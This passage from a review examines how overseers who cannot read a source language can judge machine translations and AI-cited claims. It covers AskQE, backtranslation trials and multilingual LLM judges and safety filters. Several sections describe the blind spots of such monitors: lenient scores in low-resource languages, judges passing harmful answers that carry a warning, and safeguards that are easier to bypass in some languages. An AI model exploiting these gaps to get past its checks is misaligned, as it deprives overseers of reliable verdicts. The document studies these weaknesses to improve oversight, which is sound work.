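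Using the same cut-off score for all languages is also risky. *XQ-MEval* (2026) constructed translations of controlled quality in several languages and found that metrics score translations in some languages systematically higher than translations of equal quality in others. A score of 0.8 might therefore mean a good Chinese translation but a mediocre Russian one.

### AskQE

A user can't see from a single score what might be wrong with a translation. *AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) instead uses a language model to generate questions about the original, then compares two sets of answers. The method is for outgoing translation, such as when an English speaker sends medical advice in Spanish.

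Suppose the Spanish translation of "Take two tablets every eight hours with food" is "Tome dos tabletas cada ocho días con comida", with *días* ("days") instead of *horas* ("hours"). AskQE first has a model list the facts in the English sentence, and a second program removes any that the sentence does not support. A model then writes questions from the sentence and the remaining facts. It answers them once from the original and once from a backtranslation of the Spanish, here "Take two tablets every eight days with food".

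| Question | Answer from the original | Answer from the backtranslation | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many tablets should you take? | two | two | 1.00 |
| How often should you take them? | every eight hours | every eight days | 0.67 |
| What should you take them with? | food | food | 1.00 |

The overall score is the average similarity D of the answers over N questions:

AskQE = (1/N) Σ D(answer from original, answer from backtranslation)

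The average score here is 0.89. In Ki and colleagues' test on COVID-19 texts, translations with nothing worse than a spelling mistake averaged 0.815, so a dangerous error in the dose can score better than a harmless typo. The second row is much more informative than the average because it shows the sender that the hours have become days. Counting only exact matches would lower the score to 0.67, but would also penalise answers that differ only in wording.

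The scores separated serious errors from minor ones well in translations where the researchers had inserted the errors. Translations in which a phrase had changed its meaning averaged 0.496. The separation was much weaker on real machine translations of biomedical texts, which averaged 0.736 when they had only neutral errors and 0.688 when they had a critical one. That gap is small for a program that has to accept or reject a single sentence.

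Ki and colleagues used a program to simulate the decision to accept or reject a translation, and left AskQE's effect on people's decisions to other experiments. For biomedical translations, the simulated decisions based on AskQE matched those of professional annotators 75.8 percent of the time. Agreement was 68.9 percent for a comparison of the original with its backtranslation, 63.8 percent for xCOMET and 59.6 percent for Google's MetricX.

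A cruder rule, which rejected a translation only when about five answers differed, scored 74.2 percent. AskQE generates 3.4 questions per translation on average, so this rule can rarely reject any. Accepting nearly every translation would therefore do almost as well as the best version of AskQE, probably because most of the translations were acceptable. The percentages show that AskQE uses its evidence better than the other scores do, but they are a poor measure of how many dangerous translations it rejects.

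### What backtranslation can hide or invent

AskQE can only find errors that remain after the translation is translated back into English. Ki and colleagues expect a good backtranslation system to hide few errors and at worst to add new ones, which would make users too cautious. They acknowledge earlier work showing that backtranslation alone is an unreliable measure of quality.

Back-translation can hide an error in several ways. Two mistakes can cancel out, as Somers found with "tit for tat" in 2005. A modern language model could also correct the error while translating the text back. If "hours" had been mistranslated as *días* ("days"), a model that favours likely sentences might turn it back into "hours", because taking tablets every eight days is unusual. This risk may be greater with systems that are better at guessing what a writer meant.

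Translating a text back into English hides errors in distinctions that English doesn't mark. If the machine addresses a Russian shipowner with the familiar *ты* instead of the polite *вы*, the analyst will not learn that her letter was rude, because both words translate back as "you".

Differences between languages can also make a correct translation look wrong. Finnish uses *hän* for both "he" and "she", so a correct Finnish translation of "She signed the contract" may become "He signed the contract" when translated back into English. The sender may then waste time on a good translation or replace it with a worse one. Questions like those in AskQE help a little, since harmless changes of wording don't affect the answers, but "Who signed the contract?" would still get different answers from the original and the back-translation.

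### From a translated sentence to a cited claim

Ki and colleagues tested AskQE only on translations out of English, so the analyst would have to rearrange it. She could start from the English claim, generate the question "Did the ministry confirm that the terminal had resumed loading?", have a model answer it from both the claim and the Russian story, and read the two answers. But the model has to read Russian correctly, and Ki and colleagues found that answering directly from the foreign text worked less well than answering from an English backtranslation. If she has the story translated into English by the same system that dropped the *не*, she will probably get "yes" both times.

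An overseer also has less evidence if her source is in a rarely studied language. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) covers translation into English from Pali, an ancient language of Buddhist texts. It notes that most quality estimation (QE) research uses modern language pairs with established test data, which Pali lacks.

QE is also hard to apply to cited answers, because it compares a text with its translation, while the analyst needs to know whether a claim follows from a document. If a system correctly condenses a 600-word Russian article into one sentence, a QE program that treats the sentence as a translation of the article will flag most of the content as missing. If the analyst scores a translated paragraph instead, the translation may be perfect and the paragraph may still not support the claim. For example, a minister's remark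 that loading "should resume soon" can be translated correctly but cited for the claim that loading has resumed. And when the model writes English directly from the Russian, there may be no translation to score.

A scorer may also share the translator's weaknesses. A model that misreads *не* will tend to assign a high probability to its own faulty translation. At WMT in 2025, one team submitted the same model as a translator and as a scorer, so it graded its own output by the probability it assigned to each translation. Its scores agreed with human judgments less than those of any other main entry, both in comparing systems and on the two measures combined.

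Developers can create a similar problem in training. Some tune translation models to score well on a particular metric, which then becomes a poor measure of those models' quality. When Lavie and colleagues excluded the systems that might have been tuned this way, the agreement of COMET-22, a relative of COMETKiwi that uses references, rose from 71 to 77 percent. *North Small Translate* (2026) describes a translation model that also learns to find translation errors. Human labels alone helped only marginally, so its developers used labels from a strong judge model. The new model learns to accept any error that the judge regularly overlooks.

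Language models may also share a bias toward machine-like translation. In Kim and colleagues' rankings, machine translations corrected by people came first, with an average rank of 1.3, while translations people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3. The corrected translations may simply be better, but Kim and colleagues suggest that a language model may also penalize text less when it stays close to the structure of the original.

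Using a scorer from a different developer should reduce the overlap in mistakes. *Beyond Prompts* got better results by merging three models, which suggests that their mistakes differ at least partly. The mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, though, because most large models learn from much of the same public text. If that text regularly mistranslates a port's technical term, several models may make the same mistake, and the analyst will see a high score from each.

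## Experiments with people judging translations they cannot check

A score or a backtranslation is useful to the analyst only if she makes better decisions with it than without it. Researchers test this by showing people translations that bilingual readers have already judged, asking them to accept, reject or act on each one, and counting their mistakes. Most experiments with such aids concern translations out of the participants' own language, but in a few, participants read translations into it, as the analyst does.

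### Readers without aids

Martindale and Carpuat's *Fluency Over Adequacy* (2018) analysed responses from 89 people in the United States who read five machine translations of news. After each one, they rated their trust in the system, then read a human translation of the same passage and rated their trust again. Everyone saw the same four good translations. The other translation, shown fourth, was good for one group, clumsy for another, and fluent but wrong for the third.

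The clumsy translation cut average trust in the system from 3.50 to 2.31, but trust recovered after the next good one. The fluent but wrong translation lowered trust by only 0.21, not significantly different from the change in the group that saw another good translation. Participants trusted the wrong translation about as much after reading the human version (3.11) as before (3.00). They may not have noticed that the two disagreed, which the survey did not check. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because there was only one example of each kind and the clumsy one was so garbled that half of the otherwise attentive readers misunderstood it.

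*Toward Machine Translation Literacy* reports an experiment with 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington. Each visitor helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps through the museum to find something she had lost. They saw four of her messages with English translations. For each one, they said whether the translation seemed correct, chose which of two pictures matched the message, and then learned whether they had chosen correctly. The second and third translations contained errors. One translated "Pisé letras y señales de muchos idiomas" ("I stepped on letters and signs in many languages") as "Write letters and signs of many languages". The correct picture for that message showed a floor with characters from many languages, and the wrong one showed sticky notes about favourite foreign words.

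Visitors who knew Spanish well detected every type of error. Those who knew some Spanish detected only errors that made the English awkward. The 63 visitors who knew no Spanish detected no type of error, not even awkward English, which other English speakers had recognised when the researchers prepared the test. When the translation was misleading, visitors with little or no Spanish chose the wrong picture more often, and their confidence did not drop significantly.

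The 63 visitors were split into three groups, each shown different errors, so each group had only about 21 people. Each person judged two faulty translations. A comparison that small can miss a moderate effect, and the result does not mean that none of the visitors noticed anything. But they had the least success of all the participants, and their position was the closest to the analyst's.

The researchers conclude that people who didn't know Spanish relied on the translations mainly because they had no other way to decide, not because they were sure the translations were right. Visitors misled by a translation were more likely to report comparing the Spanish with the English, but this did not help those who didn't know Spanish well. Spanish shares an alphabet and many words with English. An English reader who compares a Russian, Chinese or Arabic text with its translation will recognize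 much less.

Readers may also misjudge how well they can recognise machine output. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine", but readers still prefer human* (2026), readers correctly labelled literary excerpts as machine or human translations in 34 of 60 cases, which is close to guessing. After reading both versions of an excerpt, they identified the machine translation in 17 of 30 cases, and they were wrong in 8 of the 20 guesses they felt very or extremely confident about. All 11 readers who preferred the machine translation believed it was the human one. The experiment did not test whether readers can find errors, since a machine translation can be accurate, but it suggests that the analyst shouldn't choose which passages to check by whether they sound machine-translated.

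### Showing the original beside the translation

Some interfaces display the original text beside its translation. This would help the analyst little, since she cannot read Russian. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* suggests that even people who can read both texts may gain less than one would expect. Its 306 English-speaking participants used what they believed was a system that translated an English text into Chinese and back. The screen showed all three versions, and participants could read the two in English. The researchers had excluded two people who appeared to know Chinese.

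The final texts were two versions of the original rather than real translations. ChatGPT had rewritten one to make it easier to read, and in the other a researcher had restored much of what the rewriting left out. For simple stories, participants rated the translation quality of the more faithful version higher, at 5.85 against 5.27 on a seven-point scale. For passages from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, the ratings were almost identical (5.23 and 5.21), although the easier version's word overlap with the original was only 0.14, compared with 0.45 for the more faithful one.

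The researchers call this an evaluability gap, meaning that people can see the source but their judgement of the output does not reflect how much of the source it keeps. Participants gave only one overall rating per text, so it is unclear whether they missed the omissions or noticed them and liked the easier text anyway. The researchers also collected the ratings of the two versions in different periods and used only two texts of each kind.

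Despite these limits, the result matters to developers who hire bilingual raters, because a rater who gives one overall score to a difficult text may reward a smooth translation that leaves things out, even though they could have found the omissions by looking for them. Two automatic metrics scored the more faithful versions higher for both kinds of text.

### Confidence-weighted accuracy

Someone who is unsure about a translation can ask for help, so a mistake made with full confidence is usually more dangerous than a hesitant one. Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, therefore used a measure called confidence-weighted accuracy (CWA), and Ki and colleagues later adopted it. After each decision, participants rate their confidence c from 1 to 5. Over N decisions,

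CWA = (1/N) Σ s × c/5

where s is +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one. The result lies between −1 and 1.

Suppose two analysts each judge four translations and get three right. The first rates their confidence at 5, 4 and 4 for the correct judgments and 1 for the wrong one, for a score of (5 + 4 + 4 − 1)/20 = 0.60. The second rates hers at 2, 3 and 2 for the correct judgments and 5 for the wrong one, for a score of (2 + 3 + 2 − 5)/20 = 0.10. Both are 75 percent accurate, but the second is most confident about the one translation she misjudged.

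One weakness of CWA is that an aid that merely makes people more confident will raise the score of anyone who is right more than half the time. An analyst who gets three out of four decisions right scores 0.30 if she always reports a confidence of 3 and 0.50 if she always reports 5, although she knows no more about which decision is wrong. CWA also treats rejecting a good translation as just as serious an error as approving a dangerous one, which affects how to read the physicians' results.

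### Physicians judging discharge instructions

Mehandru and colleagues asked 65 English-speaking physicians who knew no Chinese whether they would give a Chinese machine translation to a patient who reads only Chinese. The 28 sentences came from six real sets of emergency department discharge instructions, and the researchers deliberately included sentences likely to cause errors. Three bilingual physicians had judged the accuracy and clinical risk of each translation. The participants first judged all the sentences without help. Then 35 participants judged them again with a backtranslation, and the other 30 did so with a label from a quality estimation (QE) program. The program labeled each translation as consistent with the original, keeping most of its meaning, or keeping only some of it.

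With the QE labels, the physicians' average CWA rose from 11.2 to 19.6, apparently on a scale from −100 to 100. With backtranslation it barely changed, from 7.9 to 8.6, but the backtranslation group caught far more of the dangerous errors. The table shows the share of physicians who correctly withheld the translation in each case.

| Subject of the sentence | Clinical risk | With backtranslation | With QE |
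|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis and medicines | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons draining a knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drinking enough fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Cause of a fainting episode | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| Not drinking or driving on a painkiller | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
| Painkillers to avoid | Mild | 31% | 23% |

The QE labels helped most with accurate translations. The program labelled 10 of the 15 accurate translations as consistent with the original, and a physician who approved only translations with that label would have decided correctly on 19 of the 28 sentences. However, nine translations carried a moderate to life-threatening risk, and the program labelled two of them as consistent. It labelled another five, including both high-risk ones, as keeping most of the meaning, and many physicians approved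 those. Only two of the nine received the lowest label. One was the life-threatening translation, which most of the QE group withheld.

Physicians can apply their medical knowledge to a backtranslation because it gives them words to check. When a person translated the Chinese version of the epilepsy sentence back into English, the diagnosis came out as "seizure of seizure", which any physician can see is wrong. If physicians see only a label that most of the meaning survived, they cannot tell whether the missing part was a polite phrase or a dose.

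Backtranslation can also make a good Chinese translation look bad by turning it into odd English. The QE group did better on the accurate translations and the backtranslation group on the inaccurate ones. Since the backtranslation group caught so many errors without improving its overall score, it probably also withheld many good translations. How much this matters depends on the consequences of a mistake. A hospital with an interpreter on call can tolerate many false alarms to avoid one dangerous instruction.

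The physicians were also told to assume that an interpreter had already explained everything to the patient, which may have made them more willing to approve a translation. The QE program dates from 2021, and the best recent scorers find far more of the severe errors, so newer labels might pass fewer of the risky translations.

### Four aids compared

Ki and colleagues compared four aids in their experiment with COVID-19 guidance. Each of the 73 English speakers decided whether 20 translated sentences were safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour or needed a bilingual review, first without help and then with one of the aids. The researchers analysed the answers of 72 participants.

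The four aids were a question-answer table made with AskQE, the backtranslation alone, a language model's short explanation of the translation's quality, and highlighting of suspected errors in the Spanish text. Bilingual annotators had judged half of the translations safe. The results table shows the share of correct decisions.

| Aid | Before the aid | With the aid | Good translations, with aid | Bad translations, with aid |
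|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-answer table | 0.659 | 0.765 | 0.848 | 0.687 |
| Backtranslation | 0.603 | 0.716 | 0.805 | 0.622 |
| LLM explanation | 0.634 | 0.693 | 0.709 | 0.681 |
| Error highlights | 0.593 | 0.647 | 0.753 | 0.546 |

All the aids except the highlights improved accuracy significantly. The aids ranked in the same order on CWA, from 0.488 for the tables to 0.239 for the highlights. The people who received the tables scored highest, but they had also done best without help. Backtranslation raised accuracy about as much (11.3 points) as the tables did (10.6 points), and final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two. No group judged the translations a second time without any aid, so part of every gain may come from taking a second look.

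Ki and colleagues define over-reliance as switching from a correct decision to a wrong one after seeing the aid. This happened in 7.8 percent of cases with the tables, 7.2 percent with backtranslation, 10.0 percent with highlights and 13.3 percent with explanations. They conclude that aids which let people compare texts themselves work better than aids which give a verdict.

That definition also covers people who changed their minds about a good translation, which wastes a reviewer's time but is not dangerous. A narrower definition of over-reliance, which counts only approvals of bad translations, gives different results. Participants approved 31 percent of the bad translations with the tables, 32 percent with the explanations, 38 percent with backtranslation and 45 percent with the highlights. The explanations were therefore about as good as the tables at preventing dangerous approvals,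 but they did worse overall because participants rejected more good translations.

Without an aid, participants approved 49 percent of the bad translations and 73 percent of the good ones. With every aid, they recognised good translations more often than bad ones, though the difference was small with the explanations. Bilingual annotators also found the bad translations harder to judge. On average, 80 percent of them agreed that a bad translation needed review, whereas they all agreed on the good ones. A typical bilingual annotator might therefore have scored about 0.8 on the bad translations, not far above the 0.687 that participants reached with the tables.

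In practice, far fewer than half of the translations are usually bad. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 are bad and people judge all 1,000 as accurately as in the experiment. Without help, they would catch 25 of the bad translations and send 254 good ones for review. With the tables, they would catch 34 and send 144 good ones for review, but the other 16 bad translations would still reach the neighbour.

Participants' opinions were a poor guide to how well an aid worked. They rated the explanations, the backtranslations and the tables as equally helpful (4.39 out of 5), even though their decisions differed between these aids. One participant wrote of the explanations, "Gave me the answers. I don't know Spanish." Others complained that the highlights marked Spanish words but did not show what they meant.

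### Confidence without better messages

The experiment by Zouhar and colleagues shows that users' confidence in a translation can differ greatly from its quality. The 52 participants wrote 2,486 messages for web forms, such as requests to a hotel, and a system translated them into Czech or Estonian. The researchers varied whether participants saw a backtranslation, highlights from a quality estimation (QE) program, suggested paraphrases, or a combination. Native speakers of Czech and Estonian then rated the messages.

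With backtranslation alone, participants' confidence in their messages averaged 4.15 out of 5, and the messages scored 4.24 for overall quality. With highlights alone, confidence averaged only 2.84, but quality was nearly the same at 4.13. Across all the messages, the correlation between confidence and quality was just 0.14. Participants were as confident with a fast Czech system as with a slower and better one, and the researchers suggest that the faster system's speed made up for its weaker translations.

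Backtranslation sometimes helped. One participant wrote "I teach my son English", and the Czech version said that he taught his son an Englishman. After the participant changed "English" to "English language", the translation was correct. But rewording could also make the Czech worse, as it did when another participant changed "has expired" to "is out of date".

These results probably differ from Ki and colleagues' because the tasks differed. Most of the messages were already good, so there was little to improve. In about 69 percent of cases, the researchers found no earlier complete version, so most participants apparently never tried a second wording. Ki and colleagues made half of their translations bad and asked only for a decision, which gave the aid many more chances to help. Deng and colleagues warned in 2022 that nobody knew whether such aids help people trust the right translations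 or make them trust all translations more. These results suggest that backtranslation can do either, depending on how many errors there are to find and what people can do about them.

### What carries over to incoming translation

All participants in the three trials of aids knew what the text was supposed to say. A physician who sees "seizure of seizure" can compare it with a correct English sentence, but the analyst doesn't have one.

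Ki and colleagues describe how their aids would have to change for people who can read the translation. Backtranslation would no longer be suitable, the question-answer tables would have to compare the translation with a new translation of the source, and the explanations would need to be in the reader's language. The highlights could stay as they were. The analyst could read the highlighted words, which would remove the main complaint against highlights, so their poor result is weak evidence about her case.

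The accuracy figures probably don't carry over to other languages or longer texts. Participants may have picked up hints from the Spanish, such as familiar words or a sentence that was too short, and Russian or Chinese would give them fewer. All three trials also used short texts, mostly single sentences. In Ki and colleagues' trial, the task took a median of 15 minutes, or 45 seconds per sentence. At that pace, a report of 100 sentences would take 75 minutes, and few people would give the last sentence as much attention as the first.

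The translations and aids came from older systems, and Ki and colleagues deliberately inserted the errors in their translations. Current systems make fewer errors, but the remaining ones are not necessarily easier to catch.

The tendency to approve bad translations is more likely to carry over to overseers who cannot read the sources. It appeared in Ki and colleagues' trial, where participants could read the original, and the museum visitors, who read incoming translations, were also often misled.

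### Intelligence analysts reading Persian comments

Two more recent trials tested aids for people who read incoming translations. In *Improving MT-enabled Triage Performance with Multiple MT Outputs*, Martindale and Carpuat (2025) worked with 26 analysts at a US intelligence agency who knew little or no Persian. The analysts read machine translations of comments from Iranian news sites about the war in Ukraine, Hezbollah and ISIS. They decided whether each comment was relevant, whom it was about, and whether it was positive or negative. When analysts mark a document as relevant in their normal work, a human translator then translates it. A misleading machine translation can waste the translator's time or make the analyst discard a document that nobody will look at again.

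Twelve analysts saw one neural machine translation of each comment, and 14 saw two from different systems. Each analyst worked both with and without an additional translation from an older system based on dictionaries and rules. With a single neural translation, analysts correctly identified the subject of a comment almost 80 percent of the time and its attitude 70.5 percent of the time. Their accuracy on attitude was only 4.8 percentage points lower when the translation was potentially misleading, perhaps because the rest of the conversation gave them clues.

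A second neural translation significantly improved their decisions about relevance, and the rule-based translation significantly improved their identification of the subject. The rule-based translation reads badly, but each word in it corresponds to particular words in the original, and it prints the alternatives when a word is ambiguous, such as "who/when". For the sentence about the ministry and the grain terminal, a rule-based system would probably print a "not", which would alert the analyst to the contradiction.

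The trial may overstate how much a second translation helps with ordinary text, because the researchers selected conversations so that every task included at least two comments with a misleading first translation and a usable second one. They also chose systems with substantially different training data, to make shared mistakes less likely, and prepared the translations before large language models were available. Two current models may agree more often, including when both are wrong.

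### Deciding which sentences to have retranslated

*Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which people chose whether to trust a translation or pay for a better one. The 45 participants heard French passages and saw an English machine translation of each sentence, along with a question about the passage. They could replace the machine translation of any sentence with a professional one. A small language model then answered the question from the resulting English text, so participants could not rely on their own general knowledge.

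Participants earned 12 points for a correct answer if they had replaced no sentences. In a four-sentence passage, each replacement took away three points, so a participant who replaced all four earned nothing for a correct answer. Participants lost six points for a wrong answer. The analyst faces a similar trade-off when she has a limited budget for a Russian translator.

In 11 of the 16 passages, a translation error led the model to the wrong answer. Someone who accepted every translation would therefore have got 31 percent of the questions right. Participants without an aid got 65 percent right, so they repaired roughly half of the harmful errors.

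Participants with intermediate or fluent French improved as the game went on, but those with only basic French did not. They tended to replace more sentences over time, apparently to avoid the penalty, without getting better at choosing the right ones. The researchers had sorted participants partly by how well they rated translations in a separate task, so some of the difference between the groups may reflect that skill rather than their French. It is also unclear from the trial how people with no French would do.

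The participants learned most easily from incomplete or unnatural English and from words the system had misheard. They learned little from the subject of a passage, even though the system made more errors on sports than on science. A fluent translation that wrongly leaves out a "not" would give them neither of the first two cues.

Some participants also saw the system's transcription of the French, and others saw highlights on suspected errors in the English. The highlights produced the highest accuracy, 70 percent, but the lowest average score, 38.5 points compared with 46.9 without an aid. The researchers attribute this to over-selection, since people often replaced highlighted text whether or not it affected the answer.

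However, the lower average comes entirely from the fluent speakers, who scored 43 points with highlights and 71 without an aid. Participants with basic French scored slightly higher with highlights than without an aid (41.8 points against 39.6) and were more accurate (69 percent against 64). They scored lower with the transcription (34.0 points), perhaps because they could not read much of it. With four or five people in each of these groups, the differences are only weak evidence that highlights may suit an overseer who doesn't know the language.

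The highlights were also probably better than an overseer could expect, because the program that produced them had compared the machine translation with a correct English version of each passage. Without such a version, the analyst would need highlights from a program that reads the Russian itself.

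## Automated judges, safety filters and reasoning monitors across languages

The analyst could give a language model the Russian story and the English sentence that cites it, and ask whether the story supports the sentence. Researchers call a model that grades another model's output an LLM judge. It answers in seconds and can explain its verdict in English. But the analyst can't read the Russian to check the verdict, so she needs to know whether judges are as good in Russian as in English, and whether they make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the report.

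### Correct answers in 25 languages

A good judge gives an answer the same verdict in every language. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five models as judges on questions about a passage, maths problems, summaries, dialogues and translations from English. The material came in parallel versions, covering 25 languages in all. The models judged only the correct answers supplied with the data, so a perfect judge would have accepted every one.

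The researchers report an average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3, and the values they list for yes-or-no verdicts average 0.24. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is how often the judge gives an answer the same verdict in two languages. Pₑ is how often two verdicts would match by chance, given the share of answers the judge accepts. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

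A judge can have a low kappa even when its verdicts rarely differ between languages. On questions about a passage, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7 percent of the answers, so any two of its verdicts would match 95.4 percent of the time by chance. Its kappa of 0.14 corresponds to actual agreement of about 96 percent. GPT-4o accepted 92.0 percent of the answers and had a higher kappa, 0.37, even though its verdicts matched only about 91 percent of the time and so differed between languages more than twice as often as GPT-3.5's.

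The translation results are harder to explain away. Llama 3.3 accepted only 54 percent of the human translations from English. Its verdicts on translations of the same sentence into two languages matched about 58 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

The agreement between a judge's English verdicts and its verdicts in other languages also varied by language. On questions about a passage, the kappas for Spanish and German were between 0.30 and 0.61. On maths problems, Llama's Telugu and English verdicts had a kappa of 0.002, meaning they matched about as often as expected by chance. Larger models were not reliably more consistent, and neither was Aya Expanse, a model trained specifically for many languages. GPT-4o became somewhat more consistent when it had to explain its grades.

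### Wrong answers

The most dangerous mistake a judge can make for an overseer is approving a wrong answer, which a test with only correct answers can't measure. A year later, the same two researchers and a colleague added wrong answers in *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (Liu, Fan and Fu, 2026). They paired each of 311 exam questions once with the right answer and once with a wrong one, in 23 languages. They compared GPT-6.1, an open Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, and Jev, a much cheaper model that outputs only the probabilities of the possible verdicts.

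GPT-6.1 gave the same verdict as it did in English 97.8 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.95 across all languages. The two tests used different tasks, so the rise in kappa from 0.3 to 0.95 doesn't measure progress. Still, inconsistency between languages is a much smaller problem for a strong current judge on questions like these. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, on which guessing would score 50. The languages did not include Russian.

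| Language | GPT-6.1 | Jev | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97.3 | 93.6 | 89.9 |
| Chinese | 96.8 | 91.5 | 85.7 |
| Arabic | 94.7 | 90.7 | 85.0 |
| Albanian | 96.6 | 92.9 | 87.1 |
| Burmese | 94.9 | 83.8 | 66.4 |
| Yoruba | 93.1 | 74.9 | 68.8 |

The two weaker judges, Jev and Qwen, made different mistakes. In languages with little training data, 8.3 percent of Jev's verdicts accepted a wrong answer that it had rejected in English, compared with 1.0 percent of GPT-6.1's. Such mistakes would let errors past the overseer. Qwen more often rejected a right answer that it had accepted in English, which would lead the overseer to check that answer again.

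Other judges are also lenient towards less common languages. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) gave a range of judges the same instructions and responses in 23 languages, and found that responses in languages with less data got higher scores. The judges tended to give higher scores when they were less certain, but this did not explain the whole effect.

Developers can easily miss this bias because they usually test whether a judge scores the better of two answers higher. Suppose a judge gives a good English answer 8 points and a bad one 4, and gives the same answers 9 and 7 in Yoruba. It ranks both pairs correctly, but a filter that accepts every answer scoring above 6 would block the bad answer in English and accept it in Yoruba. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* found judges that ranked more than 90 percent of pairs correctly, yet their acceptance rates under a single cut-off differed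 by up to 43 percent between languages.

### Whether a source supports a sentence

Exam questions mostly test what the judge knows, but the analyst wants to know whether a document supports a claim. Liu, Fan and Fu also asked their judges whether 2,034 sentences from AI answers in English, French, German, Hindi and Spanish were supported by the passages the answers came from. GPT-6.1's balanced accuracy was only 73.5 percent, and Qwen's was 74.1. GPT-6.1 did slightly better in Hindi (75.1) than in English (72.1), so language was not the main difficulty. Auto-ARGUE's scores for citation support were likewise far above the human scores even on English sources.

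Suppose a report has 100 sentences, 10 of them unsupported, and the judge is right 73.5 percent of the time on supported and unsupported sentences alike. It would flag about 7 of the 10 unsupported sentences, but also about 24 of the 90 supported ones. Checking a sentence with GPT-6.1 cost about half a cent in this test, so checking the whole report would cost about 50 cents. The analyst could use the flags to decide which sentences to send to a Russian speaker first, but couldn't treat the other 69 as checked.

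The researchers ran GPT-6.1 with little reasoning and allowed it only a one-word answer, so it may be able to do better. They also asked the judges whether summaries contained claims not in the original article. GPT-6.1 scored 75.3 percent in Russian, well below Jev (89.4) and Qwen (88.9), but it scored highest in Chinese. These differences are uncertain because there were only about 100 summaries per language, but they are a reason not to assume that the strongest general model is the best judge. In both tests, the text and its source were in the same language, whereas the analyst's judge would have to compare an English sentence with a Russian story.

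### Where researchers test their judges

An automated judge's performance in English is weak evidence of its performance in other languages, but researchers often have no other evidence. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 papers from the main archive of language-technology research. In 23 of them, the researchers had compared the judge with people or with known answers in at least one language, sometimes only English. One team, for example, built a judge of dialogue for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but compared it with human ratings only in English.

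Eight papers reported no such comparison, and three of these used judges on languages with little data, such as Nepali and Yoruba. Fifteen papers relied on a single model family. The review covers papers published up to November 2025, so practice may have improved since.

The judge's instructions need testing too, and testing again when the developer changes the model or adds a language, even if they worked well before. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, collected more than a million scores from four open models in 27 languages. Translating the instructions into each text's language raised the average score Gemma 3 gave by 0.83 on a five-point scale and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32 for the same texts. Translated instructions made almost no difference to Jev's accuracy.

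### Safety tests in ten languages

Developers also use judges to test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and they use similar models as safety filters in products. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise in which AI safety institutes and government offices from eight countries and the European Union had people check such a judge. They gave two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, prompts about privacy, crime and intellectual property in ten languages, and newly translated more than 6,000 prompts. A model from a third family judged whether each response was acceptable, and human annotators then judged it as well.

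Human evaluators judged one model's responses acceptable 85.1 percent of the time on average and the other's 73.7 percent. Results in other languages were mostly a little worse than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15 percent of it. English was not the safest language on privacy, where the best other language scored about 8 points higher for one model and 14 for the other. Safeguards have been easier to bypass deliberately in some languages than in English.

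The judge disagreed with the annotators on 18.9 percent of responses in Japanese, 15.0 percent in Telugu, 10.6 percent in Mandarin and 8.9 percent in Farsi. It disagreed on no more than 5 percent in English, Cantonese, Malay and Swahili. The amount of training data can't explain this order, since Japanese has far more than Swahili. Some of the differences may come from the annotators, because most languages had only a few annotators and each country's institute supplied its own.

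The judge and the human annotator disagreed most often about responses that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help. Asked whether a lock of a named person's hair would work for a DNA test, one model explained what the test would require and recommended legal advice. The judge accepted this response because it was factual and contained a warning, but the annotator rejected it because the detail amounted to encouragement. An auditor who can't read Japanese and relies on the judge's verdicts would therefore probably think the model safer than Japanese readers do.

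Refusals also take different forms in different languages. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid a direct "no", which would be impolite. Canadian annotators saw refusals in Cantonese that only steered the user towards legal alternatives. A program that recognises refusals by phrases such as "I can't help with that" would undercount such indirect refusals.

Both models in the exercise are old, and each language had only one full run, so the rates are weak evidence about current products. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a more recent brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. It states that developers rarely do safety training in languages other than English, and when they do, they cover only a few widely used ones. When safety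 is worse in another language, it remains unclear whether the model or a separate product filter has failed. The brief therefore recommends testing the two separately, and validating judges for each language and culture before relying on them.

### Language drift

A model can understand a foreign source and still answer in a language the user didn't ask for. In the joint exercise, Vij and colleagues saw mixed-language responses in every language except English and French. Retrieved documents make this more likely. In *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Li, Xu and Xie (2025) kept the question, instructions and worked examples in one language and changed only the language of the retrieved passages. They tested two small models (7 and 8 billion parameters) in English, Chinese, Arabic and Russian.

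When the questions and passages were both in Chinese, 92.0 percent of the answers were in Chinese. With Chinese questions and English passages, the share fell to 68.4 percent. Worked examples with reasoning steps improved the answers but also increased drift into other languages. The models mostly drifted into English, even when the question and passages were in other languages, such as Chinese and Arabic. Drift typically began partway through the reasoning.

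Li and colleagues conclude that the models understood the passages and failed only to stay in the right language, because English words are so common in training. Their evidence only partly supports this. Answers scored better after the researchers translated the stray text into the right language, but GPT-4o judged only 42 to 63 percent of the answers to match the reference in meaning. In 17 to 31 percent of the drifted cases, the model also answered a slightly different question. In most of the rest, it only wrote a name differently.

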